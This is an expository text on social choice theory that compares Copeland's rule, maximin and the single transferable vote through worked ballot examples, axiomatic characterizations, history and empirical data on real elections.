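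In the nine-voter election, A loses only to B. A beats C and D, both of whom beat B. If some contests are tied, x still does better than y against at least one third candidate, by the same reasoning.

The proof also shows that if every member of a group beats every candidate outside it, the Copeland winner must belong to that group, because no outsider can reach a member through a chain of wins.

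Usually, other candidates meet the guarantee as well as the winner. Social choice theorists call all the candidates who meet it the uncovered set. On the nine ballots, this set contains A, B, C and D. E fails because its shortest route to A has three steps: E beats C, C beats B and B beats A. In *A characterization of the Copeland solution*, Sanver and Selçuk (2010) single out the Copeland winner by adding up the steps each candidate needs to reach every rival: one for each rival beaten directly, two for each rival reached through one intermediate, and so on. A needs 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 steps, while B, C and D need 6 each and E needs 8. Sanver and Selçuk proved that, without tied contests, the Copeland winners are exactly the candidates with the smallest total. A Condorcet winner has the smallest total possible, m − 1, so Copeland's rule can be seen as choosing the candidate closest to being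 a Condorcet winner.

### Reversing a cycle

In 1980, Ariel Rubinstein gave the first characterization of Copeland's rule, a set of conditions that only this rule satisfies. His result covers the full ranking of candidates by number of wins. Dominique Henriet extended it in 1985 to allow tied head-to-head contests, and added three characterizations of the version that picks only the winners. According to Sanver and Selçuk, all of these results assume that reversing a majority cycle doesn't change the outcome. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the outcome must stay the same when all three results are reversed.

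Copeland's rule meets this condition because each candidate in a cycle gets one win and one loss from it, and reversing the cycle doesn't change that. In the nine-voter election, reversing the cycle through all five candidates changes no scores, so A still wins.

Together with two other conditions, this one is enough to derive Copeland's rule, at least when no contest is tied. The other two are neutrality, which Young also required for the Borda count, and a strict form of monotonicity, under which a winner or joint winner who turns a loss into a win becomes the only winner. If two sets of results give every candidate the same number of wins, the contests in which they differ can always be split into cycles, and reversing those cycles one at a time turns one set into the other. Each reversal leaves the outcome unchanged, so the outcome can depend only on how many wins each candidate has.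 By neutrality, candidates with equally many wins must fare equally, and monotonicity then puts candidates with more wins ahead.

Young's characterization of the Borda count also treats a cycle as containing no information, but only when all the margins in the cycle are equal, whereas the condition here applies whatever the margins are. In the cycle through all five candidates, B beats A 6–3 and the other four contests end 5–4, yet the condition treats all five wins alike. Anyone who thinks a 6–3 result is better evidence of what voters want than a 5–4 result will reject the condition.

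### Should the size of a win count?

The main criticism of Copeland's rule is that it ignores how big the wins are. A wins the nine-voter election although two-thirds of the voters prefer B to A, and two of A's three victories are by a single vote. If the voter with ballot ACDBE swaps the first two candidates, C beats A 5–4 and wins the election with three victories to A's two. But B's 7–2 win over E could shrink to 5–4 or grow to 9–0 without changing anybody's score. The result also depends on who stands. An extra candidate may give some rivals another win and not others, so adding clones can change the winner.

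Llull counted only who won each head-to-head contest and ignored the margin. Hägele and Pukelsheim connect this with his belief that God had a single choice and that voting was a way to find it. They compare each contest to a trial by combat, which proved the victor right whether the fight was easy or hard.

The modern defence of Copeland's rule starts from elections with two candidates. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for such elections that treats voters alike, treats the candidates alike and makes a leading or tied candidate the winner whenever a voter moves towards that candidate. *The axiomatic characterizations of majority voting and scoring rules* (Merlin 2003) gives a short proof. Under majority rule, a candidate who wins by one vote takes office with the same powers as one who wins by a landslide. Copeland's rule likewise counts every head-to-head win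 equally, whatever the margin. On this view, giving a 7–2 win more weight than a 5–4 win would give some majority decisions more authority than others.

This argument is convincing for each contest on its own, but May's theorem doesn't cover contests that conflict. In a cycle, any choice of winner overrules at least one majority, and overruling a majority of one vote goes against fewer people than overruling a majority of five. Someone can accept that a majority should decide each contest and still want to know the size of each majority before choosing which to overrule.

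## Maximin: judging a candidate by its worst contest

Under maximin, the size of a majority matters, but only in one contest per candidate. A candidate's score is the number of votes it gets in its weakest head-to-head contest, which is the smallest entry in its row of the pairwise table:

maximin score of x = the smallest N(x,y) over all rivals y

The candidate with the highest score wins. These are the scores in the nine-voter election:

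| Candidate | Row of the pairwise table | Maximin score | Worst defeat | Losing margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 6, 5 | 3 | 3–6 against B | 3 |
| B | 6, 3, 4, 7 | 3 | 3–6 against C | 3 |
| C | 4, 6, 5, 4 | **4** | 4–5 against A and E | **1** |
| D | 3, 5, 4, 5 | 3 | 3–6 against A | 3 |
| E | 4, 2, 5, 4 | 2 | 2–7 against B | 5 |

C wins, although no voter ranks C first. C loses two contests, each by a single vote, while every other candidate loses at least one contest by three votes or more. B's 7–2 win over E, which decided the election under the Borda count, and A's three victories, which decided it under Copeland's rule, make no difference under maximin.

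With complete ballots, the margin of x over y is 2N(x,y) − n, so a candidate's lowest support and largest losing margin come from the same contest:

largest losing margin of x = n − 2 × (maximin score of x)

For C this gives 9 − 8 = 1. The candidate with the highest score is therefore the one with the smallest worst defeat, which is why the rule is also commonly called minimax. A Condorcet winner always wins alone, because it gets more than n/2 votes in every contest and every other candidate gets fewer than n/2 against it.

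### The fewest extra voters

Each extra voter who ranks C first improves C's margin against every rival by one vote. C's worst margin is −1, so two extra voters would make C the Condorcet winner. A, B and D would each need four such voters, and E would need six. Holliday and Pacuit (2023) point out in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* that, in any profile, the maximin winner is the candidate who needs the fewest extra first-place voters to become the Condorcet winner.

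Copeland's rule also picks the candidate closest to being a Condorcet winner, but it measures closeness by the number of contests whose results would have to be reversed. A has one such contest, and C has two. In *Minimax is the best electoral system after all*, Richard Darlington objects that people judge how close an election was by counting voters, not the candidates someone failed to beat. On that view, a candidate who lost two contests by one vote each came closer than one who lost a single contest by three votes.

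Levin and Nalebuff (1995), in *An Introduction to Vote-Counting Schemes*, describe the maximin winner in a cycle as the "least-objectionable" candidate. That fits C, whom seven of the nine voters rank second or third. Whether this is a good reason to elect C depends on the office. A chair who must work with every faction needs few determined opponents, but a voter who thinks a winner should be somebody's first choice will find C a strange winner.

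The scores are also a poor guide to who came second. In an example of Levin and Nalebuff's with 100 voters, A beats B 61–39, C 63–37 and D 64–36. All three losers have their worst result against A, so maximin uses only those results and ranks them B, C, D. But among themselves, D beats both B and C, and C beats B, which gives the reverse order.

### Condorcet, Simpson and Kramer

The idea behind the rule goes back to Condorcet's essay of 1785. When majorities conflict, Condorcet wanted to accept them one at a time, "beginning with those possessing the largest", in Levin and Nalebuff's translation. In a cycle of three candidates, this means accepting the two larger majorities and ignoring the smallest. The candidate who lost by the smallest majority is then unbeaten, and is also the maximin winner. With four or more candidates, the largest majorities can form a cycle, and Condorcet did not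 explain what to do then.

Paul Simpson proposed maximin for any number of candidates in 1969, and Gerald Kramer did so independently in 1977. Darlington (2018) reports in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* that the economist Duncan Black had described the rule in 1958 without recommending it. Maximin found few supporters for decades. In 2017 the Condorcet Internet Voting Service (CIVS) made it the default. The website had run more than 25,000 private elections and polls by the time Darlington wrote.

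### What singles out maximin with three candidates

May's theorem covers only elections with two candidates. Holliday and Pacuit extend it to three. They keep May's equal treatment of voters and of candidates, and they require that a winner or joint winner become the only winner if one voter moves that candidate from last place to first. To these conditions they add four more:

- Positive involvement: if x wins and one more voter turns up who ranks x first, x still wins.
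- Near immunity to spoilers: if a would be the only winner without b in the race, and a beats b head to head, then adding b cannot make a lose unless b wins.
- Homogeneity: if every ballot is doubled, each winner still wins.
- Block preservation: if six new voters cast the six possible rankings, one each, each winner still wins.

Any rule for two or three candidates that meets all these conditions must choose from the maximin winners, though it may break ties between them.

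Maximin satisfies positive involvement because a new voter who ranks x first adds one vote to every entry in x's row, which raises x's score by exactly one. No other candidate's score can rise by more than one, so none can overtake x.

Maximin is immune to spoilers. Suppose a would win without b in the race, and a beats b head to head. When b enters, a gains no new defeat, and the other candidates' worst defeats can only stay the same or grow. So a's worst defeat is still smaller than any of theirs, and only b could do better. If b does, b wins and is therefore not a spoiler. Maximin also meets a slightly stronger condition, in which a may be only a joint winner before b enters.

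Under maximin, a losing candidate can change the result without meeting the definition of a spoiler. In the nine-voter election, if B withdrew, A would beat every remaining candidate and win. B therefore keeps A from winning, but does not count as a spoiler because B beats A 6–3.

The theorem depends mostly on positive involvement. Take the earlier profile with four ABC ballots, three BCA and two CAB, where A beats B 6–3, B beats C 7–2 and C beats A 5–4. Maximin elects A. Suppose another rule elected C, and four more voters cast CBA ballots. By positive involvement, C would have to keep winning, but B would now beat both A and C 7–6, making B the Condorcet winner. Suppose instead that the rule elected B, and two more voters cast BAC ballots. B would have to keep winning, although A would now beat both B and C 6–5.

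So no rule that satisfies positive involvement and always elects the Condorcet winner can elect B or C here. Holliday and Pacuit prove, rather than assume, that the rule elects Condorcet winners when there are three candidates, using near immunity to spoilers and the other conditions. If the margins run the opposite way round the cycle, the argument excludes only one of the two losing candidates, and the proof needs responsiveness, homogeneity and block preservation to exclude the other.

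The Borda count meets every condition in the theorem except near immunity to spoilers. Among rules that always elect the Condorcet winner, the more common failure is positive involvement. For instance, a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and the STV winner otherwise, fails positive involvement with only three candidates.

Brandt and colleagues proved a related theorem with a shorter list of conditions: the rule elects the Condorcet winner, satisfies positive involvement and homogeneity, and never makes a candidate the sole winner because a voter who ranks that candidate last has been added. They also cite Moulin's 1988 result that with three candidates and a fixed order for breaking ties, no voter can do better under maximin by staying home, but that with four or more, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is open to this no-show paradox.

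### Margins against winning votes

Truncated ballots complicate the definition, because some voters take no part in some contests. Suppose four voters name only B, three cast ABC and two cast CAB. A beats B 5–4 and C 3–2, so A is the Condorcet winner. But the four voters who name only B rank neither A nor C, so A's smallest entry is 3. B's smallest entry is 4, so the formula at the start would elect B.

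To avoid this, the two most common versions for truncated ballots look only at defeats. The margins version measures x's defeat by y as the margin, N(y,x) − N(x,y). The winning-votes version measures it as N(y,x), the number of voters on the winning side. Both elect the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and with complete ballots they always agree. They can disagree when voters leave candidates out, as in this election with four ballots that name only B, two ABC and five CAB:

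| Contest | Result | Margin | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 7–4 | 3 | 7 |
| B beats C | 6–5 | **1** | 6 |
| C beats A | 5–2 | 3 | **5** |

C wins by margins because it has the smallest defeat. A wins by winning votes because only five voters put C above A. The two measures differ in how they treat the four voters who express no preference between A and C. A's 5–2 defeat is as serious as a 7–4 defeat by margins, but less serious by winning votes, which counts only the five voters who prefer C.

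Suppose two more voters cast the ballot ACB. C beats B 7–6 and still beats A, now 5–4, so C is the Condorcet winner and wins under both versions. Under winning votes, A was winning until these two supporters voted. Holliday and Pacuit give a similar example and take it as a reason to prefer margins, since the margins version satisfies positive involvement on truncated ballots too. This is because each new voter who ranks x first cuts each of x's losing margins by one, and no rival's losing margin shrinks by more than one.

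Ding and colleagues counted how often the two versions elect different candidates in four collections of elections. The versions can differ only when there is no Condorcet winner.

| Collection | Elections | Without a Condorcet winner | Share of those with different winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Voting (online polls) | 974 | 205 | 3% |
| CIVS (online polls) | 22,477 | 6,050 | 9% |
| PrefLib, political elections | 364 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
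| Otis, political elections | 458 | 2 | 1 of 2 |

In the CIVS polls, 9 per cent of the elections without a Condorcet winner is about 2.4 per cent of all elections. The political figures come from only three elections, too few to give a useful rate. But the choice would have decided who took office in a Glasgow ward in 2007 and a Minneapolis ward in 2021.

### Electing a Condorcet loser

With four candidates, maximin can elect a candidate who loses every contest. Suppose 15 voters cast complete ballots: two each for DABC, DBCA and DCAB, and three each for ABCD, BCAD and CABD. Six voters rank D first, and the other nine rank D last.

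| N(row, column) | A | B | C | D | Maximin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 10 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| **B** | 5 | – | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| **C** | 10 | 5 | – | 9 | 5 |
| **D** | 6 | 6 | 6 | – | **6** |

D loses to A, B and C by 9–6 each but wins the election under maximin. A, B and C form a cycle in which each loses one contest 10–5, a worse defeat than any of D's. Maximin scores a candidate only by its worst contest, so it doesn't matter that D has three defeats and the others have one each.

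The Borda count and Copeland's rule both put D last. A, B and C each have a Borda score of 24 and a Copeland score of 2, while D has 18 and 0. Both rules tie A, B and C because the ballots treat them symmetrically.

Maximin cannot elect a Condorcet loser when there are only three candidates. If one of the other two beats the other, it is the Condorcet winner, and if they tie, neither has a defeat. A Condorcet loser can win under maximin only if every other candidate has a worse defeat, which requires a cycle of at least three candidates besides the loser.

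It also cannot happen if enough voters agree that the loser is worse than the rest. Suppose a share s of the voters rank all k candidates in some group above everyone outside it. An outsider can get at most a share 1 − s of the votes against any member of the group. At least 1/k of all voters share the same favourite within the group, and that favourite gets at least 1/k of the votes against every other member. If 1/k is greater than 1 − s, the favourite has a higher score than any outsider. So the winner must come from the group if s is more than (k − 1)/k, and *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) shows that no lower threshold is enough. For a group of three, the threshold is two-thirds. In the 15-voter election, only nine voters, or 60 per cent, prefer A, B and C to D.

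Most writers treat D's victory as a serious fault, but *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* defends it with a larger version of the same election, in which 605 villagers choose a mayor. A, B and C each want a new park on a different site, and D wants to study the question further. D loses to each of the others by one vote, while A, B and C each lose to one of the other two by just over 200. Two more voters for D would make D the Condorcet winner, while any other candidate would need more than 200. Darlington also imagines a protest group forming behind each candidate who beat the winner. Electing D keeps the largest such group as small as possible.

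The argument is stronger when D loses by one vote than when D loses 9–6. Even in the village, though, the 303 people who rank D last all prefer any of the other three candidates, while those who prefer C to A disagree about whether B would be better still. Anyone who cares about agreement among a candidate's opponents has a reason to rule D out before comparing defeats.

Darlington's later paper does so, recommending that maximin be applied only within the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. A Condorcet loser is never in that group. With four candidates and an odd number of voters, the change affects the result only when ordinary maximin would elect a Condorcet loser, which was rare in Darlington's simulations. Finding 1,000 elections in which the two versions chose different winners took about a million random elections with five voters and almost 46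 million with 25. By the standard built into the simulation, the new version chose the better candidate in 849 of the 1,000 cases with five voters and 752 of the 1,000 with 25.

Holliday and Pacuit note that this repair, maximin within the Smith set, fails positive involvement once there are four candidates. They also prove that, with four candidates, a rule must elect a Condorcet loser on some profile if it treats candidates alike, responds to a winner's move from last place to first, satisfies positive involvement and near immunity to spoilers, and uses only the order of the margins from largest to smallest. So a reformer who wants to keep maximin's good behaviour when voters or candidates join an election must either accept an occasional winner like D or choose a rule that uses more information about the ballots.

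### The 64 per cent bound

Elections like the one with 15 voters require a cycle of large majorities. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, give conditions that limit the size of those majorities. In the simplest version of their model, each voter and each candidate has a position in a space with any number of dimensions, such as tax policy and foreign policy, and voters prefer whichever candidate is nearer. The electorate is so large that the voters form a smooth cloud, and its density must be log-concave, which roughly means that it has a single peak and thins out steadily in every direction. A bell curve qualifies, as does an even spread over a region without dents, but two camps with a gap between them do not.

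In a contest between x and y, a straight boundary halfway between them separates the voters who prefer x from those who prefer y. For clouds of this kind, any straight cut leaves at least 1/e of the voters, about 36.8 per cent, on the side that contains the average position. So if more than 63.2 per cent of voters (usually rounded up to 64) prefer x to y, the average position must be on x's side, and a voter there would also prefer x.

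One voter's ranking cannot be circular, so majorities that large cannot form a cycle. The candidate nearest the average position never loses a contest by more than 64 to 36, so the maximin winner's worst defeat cannot be larger than that. The 15-voter election exceeds this limit, since all three majorities in its cycle are two-thirds. The village election also exceeds it, which is unsurprising because its electorate is made up of three camps.

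The 64 per cent bound does not exclude every victory for a Condorcet loser. Levin and Nalebuff give an example with a cycle of 61, 60 and 59 per cent majorities, in which the maximin winner loses every contest 51–49. They write that a 1988 paper by Caplin and Nalebuff also rules this out in a spatial model, but the 64 per cent bound alone is too high to do so. Voters in a small electorate are also not smoothly distributed. In Darlington's simulations, which also used a spatial model, ordinary maximin elected a Condorcet loser about once in every 46,000 elections with 25 voters.

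## The single transferable vote: removing the last-placed candidate round by round

To count an STV election by hand, you sort the ballots by first choice into one pile per candidate. If one pile holds more than half of the ballots, that candidate wins. Otherwise the candidate with the smallest pile drops out, and each ballot in that pile moves to the highest-ranked candidate on it who is still in the race. You repeat this until a candidate has a majority.

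In the nine-voter election, a majority is five ballots.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | C drops out and has no ballots to pass on |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | – | 3 | 1 | E drops out, and ECBAD skips C and goes to B |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | – | 3 | – | A drops out, and ACDBE and ADCBE go to D |
| 4 | – | 4 | – | **5** | – | D wins |

C, the maximin winner, drops out first, and A, the Copeland winner, drops out third. D is behind B before the last round but wins because both of A's ballots rank D above B.

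Stopping the count once a candidate has a majority saves work without changing the winner. A ballot moves only when its candidate drops out, so a candidate who holds more than half of the ballots keeps them, and nobody can catch up. Several candidates can also drop out at once if their piles together are smaller than the next pile. C and E have one ballot between them and A has two, so C and E would both go before A. *Nine*, a book chapter on instant-runoff voting, quotes the mathematician Warren D. Smith's objection that a near-tie between two hopeless candidates holds up the whole count until officials know the exact totals. Dropping both candidates at once avoids this delay unless their piles together could reach the next candidate's.

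### Ties for last place and ballots that run out

When two candidates tie for last place, the choice of which to remove can decide the election. *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules* (Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, 2014) considers every possible way of breaking each tie and counts a candidate as a winner if at least one of them elects that candidate. In one example, there are four ballots: two ABC, one BCA and one CAB. A has two first places, and B and C have one each. If C drops out, A beats B 3–1. If B drops out, B's ballot goes to C, and A and C tie 2–2. Either can win that tie, so A and C are joint winners.

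A truncated ballot leaves the count, and is called exhausted, once every candidate ranked on it has been eliminated. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, describe a 2020 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors in which Melgar beat Engardio by 18,561 to 16,370 in the last round. About 11 per cent of the 39,322 ballots cast were no longer in the count by then, so Melgar won with 47.2 per cent of the total. Across 182 American elections in which no candidate had a majority of first places, they found that exhausted ballots often left the winner short of a majority of all ballots cast.

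FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked choice voting, says in its *Ranked choice voting FAQ* that a candidate needs more than 50 per cent of the votes to win. The winner always has a majority of the ballots still in the count, but not always of all the ballots cast. In *The Single Transferable Vote*, Tideman (1995) offers a reason to accept the smaller total: a voter who ranks only some of the candidates is in effect asking that the vote go to nobody else. This is reasonable when voters can rank as many candidates as they like, but less convincing in a city like Minneapolis, which lets them rank only three.

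Australia avoids the problem in elections to its House of Representatives by rejecting ballots that don't rank every candidate. *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences* (Delemazure and Peters, 2024) describes the burden this puts on voters, a fifth of whom had to rank ten or more candidates in 2022.

### From several seats to one

The name comes from a method for filling several seats at once. Each voter has a single vote, and the count can transfer it. A candidate who reaches a fixed quota of votes wins a seat, and any votes above the quota, the surplus, move to the next candidates on those ballots. If seats remain and nobody else has reached the quota, the lowest candidate drops out, as in the one-seat form. With N votes and K seats, the usual quota today is

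quota = N/(K + 1), rounded down, plus 1

The quota is the smallest whole number of votes that K + 1 candidates cannot all reach, where K is the number of seats. With one seat, the quota is a bare majority, and the count ends as soon as a candidate reaches it, so surplus votes are never transferred.

In an example from Tideman, 100 voters fill three seats. Two Democrats have 24 and 23 first-place votes, two Republicans have 32 and 21, and every voter ranks both candidates of one party above both candidates of the other. The quota is 26 votes. The leading Republican's six surplus votes go to the other Republican, who rises from 21 to 27, so the party that 53 voters prefer wins two of the three seats. Early versions of the method chose the surplus ballots at random, while later ones transfer an equal fraction of every ballot cast for the winning candidate.

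Thomas Wright Hill, an English schoolmaster, devised a forerunner of the single transferable vote around 1820 for electing the committee of a Birmingham society. Voters got their surplus or wasted votes back and voted again, rather than ranking the candidates. Carl Andrae, a Danish mathematician and finance minister, replaced the repeated voting with ranked ballots, and Denmark adopted the method in its constitution of 1855. Thomas Hare, a London barrister, published the same idea independently in 1857 and made it famous.

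Neither Andrae nor Hare intended the single transferable vote for single seats. The Danish law, reprinted in Hoag and Hallett's *Proportional Representation* (1926), prescribed an ordinary plurality vote wherever only one member was to be elected. Andrae's method and Hare's first version did not remove the lowest candidates one after another, the step that defines the one-seat rule. Hare added that step in 1865.

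William Robert Ware, a professor of architecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the single transferable vote to single-seat elections around 1870. According to an old pamphlet catalogued as *Wake's Method*, Condorcet had already mentioned the method, but only to condemn it, and Ware was the first to propose it for actual use. FairVote's *The History of Instant Runoff Voting* dates the first use in a government election to 1893, in Queensland. That version kept the top two candidates and removed all the others at once. Western Australia introduced one-at-a-time removal in 1908.

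The two versions can elect different people. Suppose A, B, C and D have 5, 4, 3 and 2 first-place votes, and D's voters all rank C second. Queensland's version keeps only A and B. Under the other version, D drops out first, C rises to 5 votes, and B drops out next.

Australia has used STV for its House of Representatives since 1918, and Ireland uses it to elect its president. Delemazure and Peters call it essentially the only rule for ranked ballots that countries have adopted for political office, although Nauru uses a version of the Borda count.

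### Which preferences count, and when

A ballot counts for a candidate only once everyone ranked above that candidate has dropped out. In the nine-voter election, six ballots rank B or D first, and both candidates survive to the last round, so the count uses only the first name on those ballots. D would still win however those six voters ordered the other names. If all six put C second, C would be the Condorcet winner, beating every rival head to head, but would still drop out first.

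The count ignores a voter's second choice while the first choice is still in the race, so naming a second choice cannot hurt the first. This is an advantage over the unmodified Borda count. For the same reason, a voter whose favourite reaches the final two gains nothing by ranking the favourite's main rival last.

But a ballot can also stay with one candidate while the voter's next choice drops out. The two voters with ballot BAECD rank D last, and D wins. Their second choice, A, drops out in round 3 while their ballots still count for B. If both had put A first, A would have beaten D 6–3 in the last round. Narodytska and colleagues note that STV was the first common rule under which finding a successful insincere ballot was proved NP-hard, even for a single voter. The difficulty arises only with many candidates. With five, a voter who knew all the other ballots could try all 120 rankings.

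STV also makes the count harder to organise. For the Borda count, each polling place can count its own ballots and send in one total for each candidate. For Copeland's rule and maximin, it can send in a pairwise table, which has 20 entries when there are five candidates. Under STV, nobody knows in advance which candidates will drop out, so each polling place would have to report the size of every pile for every possible group of survivors, which makes 75 numbers with five candidates. Polling places usually send every ballot, or a copy of its contents, to one place instead.

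### Four extra ballots that cancel out

Suppose four more people vote in the nine-voter election. Two cast ACDEB, and two cast the reverse, BEDCA. For any two candidates, two of the new voters prefer one and two prefer the other, so every entry in the pairwise table goes up by two and every margin stays the same.

Each candidate's Borda score rises by 8, so B still leads, with 28 points to 27 each for A and C. Every pairwise contest has the same winner as before, so the Copeland scores don't change. Each candidate's smallest pairwise entry rises by 2, and C's is still the highest, at 6. But the first-place votes are now A 4, B 5, C 0, D 3 and E 1. C and E drop out as before, which brings B to 6. This time D has the fewest votes and drops out before A. Two of D's ballots go to B and one to A, so B wins 8–5.

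| Rule | What decides the winner | Nine ballots | Thirteen ballots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | largest sum of a row in the pairwise table | B | B |
| Copeland's rule | most wins in a row | A | A |
| Maximin | largest minimum of a row | C | C |
| STV | the piles in each round | D | B |

The change in first places, rather than the change in the pairwise table, accounts for the new STV winner, as a different set of four ballots shows. If the newcomers instead cast two DABCE ballots and two of the reverse, ECBAD, the pairwise table is the same as with the first set, but the STV winner is different. A now drops out right after C, both of A's original ballots go to D, and D wins with 7 of the 13 ballots.

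This matters for opinion polls, because it is easier to ask people to compare two candidates than to rank a long list. In *Optimal Posterior E-values with Non-Convex Parameter Sets with Applications to Voting Systems*, Tuynman and Mathieu (2026) design statistical tests for polls that use pairwise comparisons, and they require the result to follow from those comparisons alone. STV doesn't meet this requirement, so even a perfect poll of head-to-head preferences could leave its winner unknown.

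### Should first choices weigh more?

A supporter of STV can argue that the ballots ACDEB and BEDCA need not cancel out, even though each reverses the other, because together they give A and B two first places each and D none. Whether that should matter depends on whether a preference between two candidates counts for more near the top of a ballot.

Ding and colleagues state the case for equal weight as a condition called Preferential Equality. If two voters both rank x immediately above y, the result must change in the same way whichever of them swaps x and y. Every rule based only on margins meets this condition, because either swap changes the same margin by the same amount. They also prove that any rule that meets Preferential Equality and some further conditions must depend only on margins.

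STV violates the condition in the 13-voter election that B won. The voters with ballots ADCBE and BECAD both rank A immediately above D, and if either voter swaps the two, A's head-to-head win over D shrinks from 8–5 to 7–6. If the BECAD voter does so, the STV count doesn't change, because the ballot stays with B to the end. If the ADCBE voter does so, A has 3 first places and D has 4, so A drops out before D, all three of A's ballots go to D, and D beats B 7–6.

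The usual defence of giving weight to first choices is that they show conviction. Between A and D, the voter with ADCBE is choosing between their two favourite candidates, and the voter with BECAD between the two they like least. *Nine* quotes a campaign pamphlet's claim that the rule elects candidates with "both strong core support and also broad appeal". The chapter's objection is that a first place depends on the competition, just as coming first in a class means little if you are the only pupil. On the nine ballots, C has no first places. If A and D withdrew, C would have four, B three and E two, although no voter had changed their mind.

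The defence also only partly matches how STV works. In the nine-voter election, the third name on ACDBE helped D to win, but the second name on DACBE never counted. Someone who only wanted to give more weight to first choices could use a scoring rule with a larger points gap between first and second place. A better argument for STV is that it treats voters equally in another sense, because each ballot counts for exactly one candidate in each round until it runs out. But STV doesn't give equal weight to every preference that voters express.

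### Majority favourites and Condorcet losers

If more than half of the voters rank the same candidate first, STV always elects that candidate, whereas the Borda count may not. Likewise, if more than half of the voters rank every member of some group of candidates above everyone else, the STV winner comes from that group. Those voters' ballots count for members of the group as long as any remain in the race, so the last remaining member would hold a majority.

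Maximin lacks this guarantee. In the earlier 15-voter election, it elected D, whom nine voters ranked last. Under STV, D leads the first count with 6 votes, and the other three candidates have 3 each. After two of those three are eliminated, the remaining one has all nine of their votes and beats D 9–6. Which of the three wins depends on how the tie for last place is broken.

A Condorcet loser can never win under STV. Once two candidates remain, every ballot that ranks either of them counts for the one it ranks higher, so the last round is an ordinary head-to-head contest, which a Condorcet loser would lose. STV can still fail to elect a Condorcet winner, who may be eliminated before the last round, as happened in Alaska in August 2022.

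### What singles out STV

Freeman and colleagues treat STV as a rule that ranks all the candidates, in reverse order of their removal. The nine-voter election gives the ranking D, B, A, E, C. Their theorem rests on three main conditions:

- Independence of bottom alternatives: taking the last-ranked candidate out of the election leaves the order of the others unchanged.
- Consistency at the bottom: if two groups of voters vote separately and at least one candidate comes last in both, then the pooled ballots put exactly those shared candidates last.
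- Independence of clones: replacing a candidate with several clones, whom every voter ranks next to one another, doesn't change the order, apart from the clones themselves.

STV is the only rule that meets these conditions, treats all voters and all candidates alike, and satisfies a few mild requirements, such as accepting any ranking that all voters agree on.

The first two conditions, with some of the mild ones, imply that the rule works in rounds and uses a scoring rule to decide who drops out. Independence of clones then determines how many points each place earns. Suppose second place earned more than third. Adding a clone of A could push C from second to third on one ballot, while D, ranked above A on another, kept its place. C would lose points and D would not, which could change who drops out even though no voter had changed their mind about either.

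All the places between first and last must therefore earn the same number of points. Freeman and colleagues show that a rule that gives points for last places can be independent of clones only if those points are positive. But the rule would then fail to remove a candidate whom every voter ranked last, so only first places can earn points.

This is a stronger argument for counting first places than the appeal to conviction, because none of the conditions refers to first places. But it applies only to rules that rank all the candidates. Freeman and colleagues do not know whether another rule of this type would qualify if only the winner mattered. Accepting the first two conditions also has a drawback, since under every rule that removes candidates by score, a winner can lose by moving up on some ballots.

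Lederer, in *Characterizations of Sequential Scoring Rules in Rank Aggregation*, sees no good reason to want consistency at the bottom. He keeps a form of the first condition but replaces consistency at the bottom with a weaker consistency condition on whole rankings. If every ranking that wins in one group also wins in the other, the pooled ballots must give exactly the first group's winning rankings. He also replaces independence of clones with minority protection, which requires that, with m candidates, anyone whom more than 1/m of the voters rank first must not come last. In the nine-voter election this protects A, B and D, who each have at least two first places. STV is again the only rule that meets these requirements together with equal treatment and a continuity condition. Each condition is easier to defend on its own, but minority protection gives first places a special status from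 the start, so people who object to that status won't accept it.

### Ballots with joint places

Some voters like two candidates equally, or don't know enough to separate them. STV as defined so far cannot count a ballot that puts both first. Many American cities treat a ballot with a joint ranking as exhausted once the count reaches the shared place. Delemazure and Peters found 899 ballots with usable joint rankings among the 206,117 from San Francisco's 2019 mayoral election. That is only 0.4 per cent, but counting such ballots differently would have changed the winner of a close city council race in Portland, Maine, in 2021.

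The rule extends to ballots with ties in two natural ways. One splits the vote, so that two joint favourites get half a vote each. The London Mathematical Society has used this version since 1999. The other, which Delemazure and Peters call Approval-IRV, gives a full vote to every candidate who shares the highest remaining place on the ballot, then removes the candidate with the fewest votes.

Splitting a vote equally among the candidates ranked joint first makes the result depend on clones, though it looks more faithful to the idea of a single vote. If a ballot ranks A and B joint first, B gets half a vote, but this falls to a third if a clone of A joins them. Under Approval-IRV, B gets a full vote in both cases.

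Delemazure and Peters prove that, among all rules that remove the lowest-scoring candidate in each round, only Approval-IRV is independent of clones and respects cohesive majorities. Respecting cohesive majorities means that if more than half of the voters put the same candidate first, alone or jointly, the winner must be someone at least one of those voters put first. Approval-IRV is also the only such rule that agrees with STV on ballots without joint places and under which a winner never loses because a voter raises that candidate to share the place just above.

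## Elections in which Borda or STV passes over the Condorcet winner

Copeland's rule and maximin always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so the four rules can then disagree only if the Borda count or STV elects someone else. STV may eliminate a compromise candidate whom few voters rank first. The Borda count may reject a candidate even when most voters rank that candidate first.

### A compromise candidate with few first places

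With three candidates and no ties, STV passes over the Condorcet winner exactly when that candidate has the fewest first places. If the Condorcet winner survives the first elimination, it wins the last round, which is a head-to-head contest. With more candidates, STV can eliminate the Condorcet winner in any round before the last, but not if more than a third of the voters rank it first. This is because a candidate's vote total never falls while it is in the race, and the lowest of three or more totals is at most a third of the votes.

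Condorcet's 1785 essay contains an election of this kind, which Barnett translates. It has 60 voters:

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 23 | ACB |
| 19 | BCA |
| 16 | CBA |
| 2 | CAB |

Condorcet argued against plurality voting with an example of 60 voters. Plurality elects A, even though C beats A 37–23 and B 41–19. STV doesn't elect C either, because C has the fewest first places, 18, and is eliminated. Sixteen of those ballots go to B and two to A, so B wins 35–25. The Borda count elects C, with 78 points to 54 for B and 48 for A.

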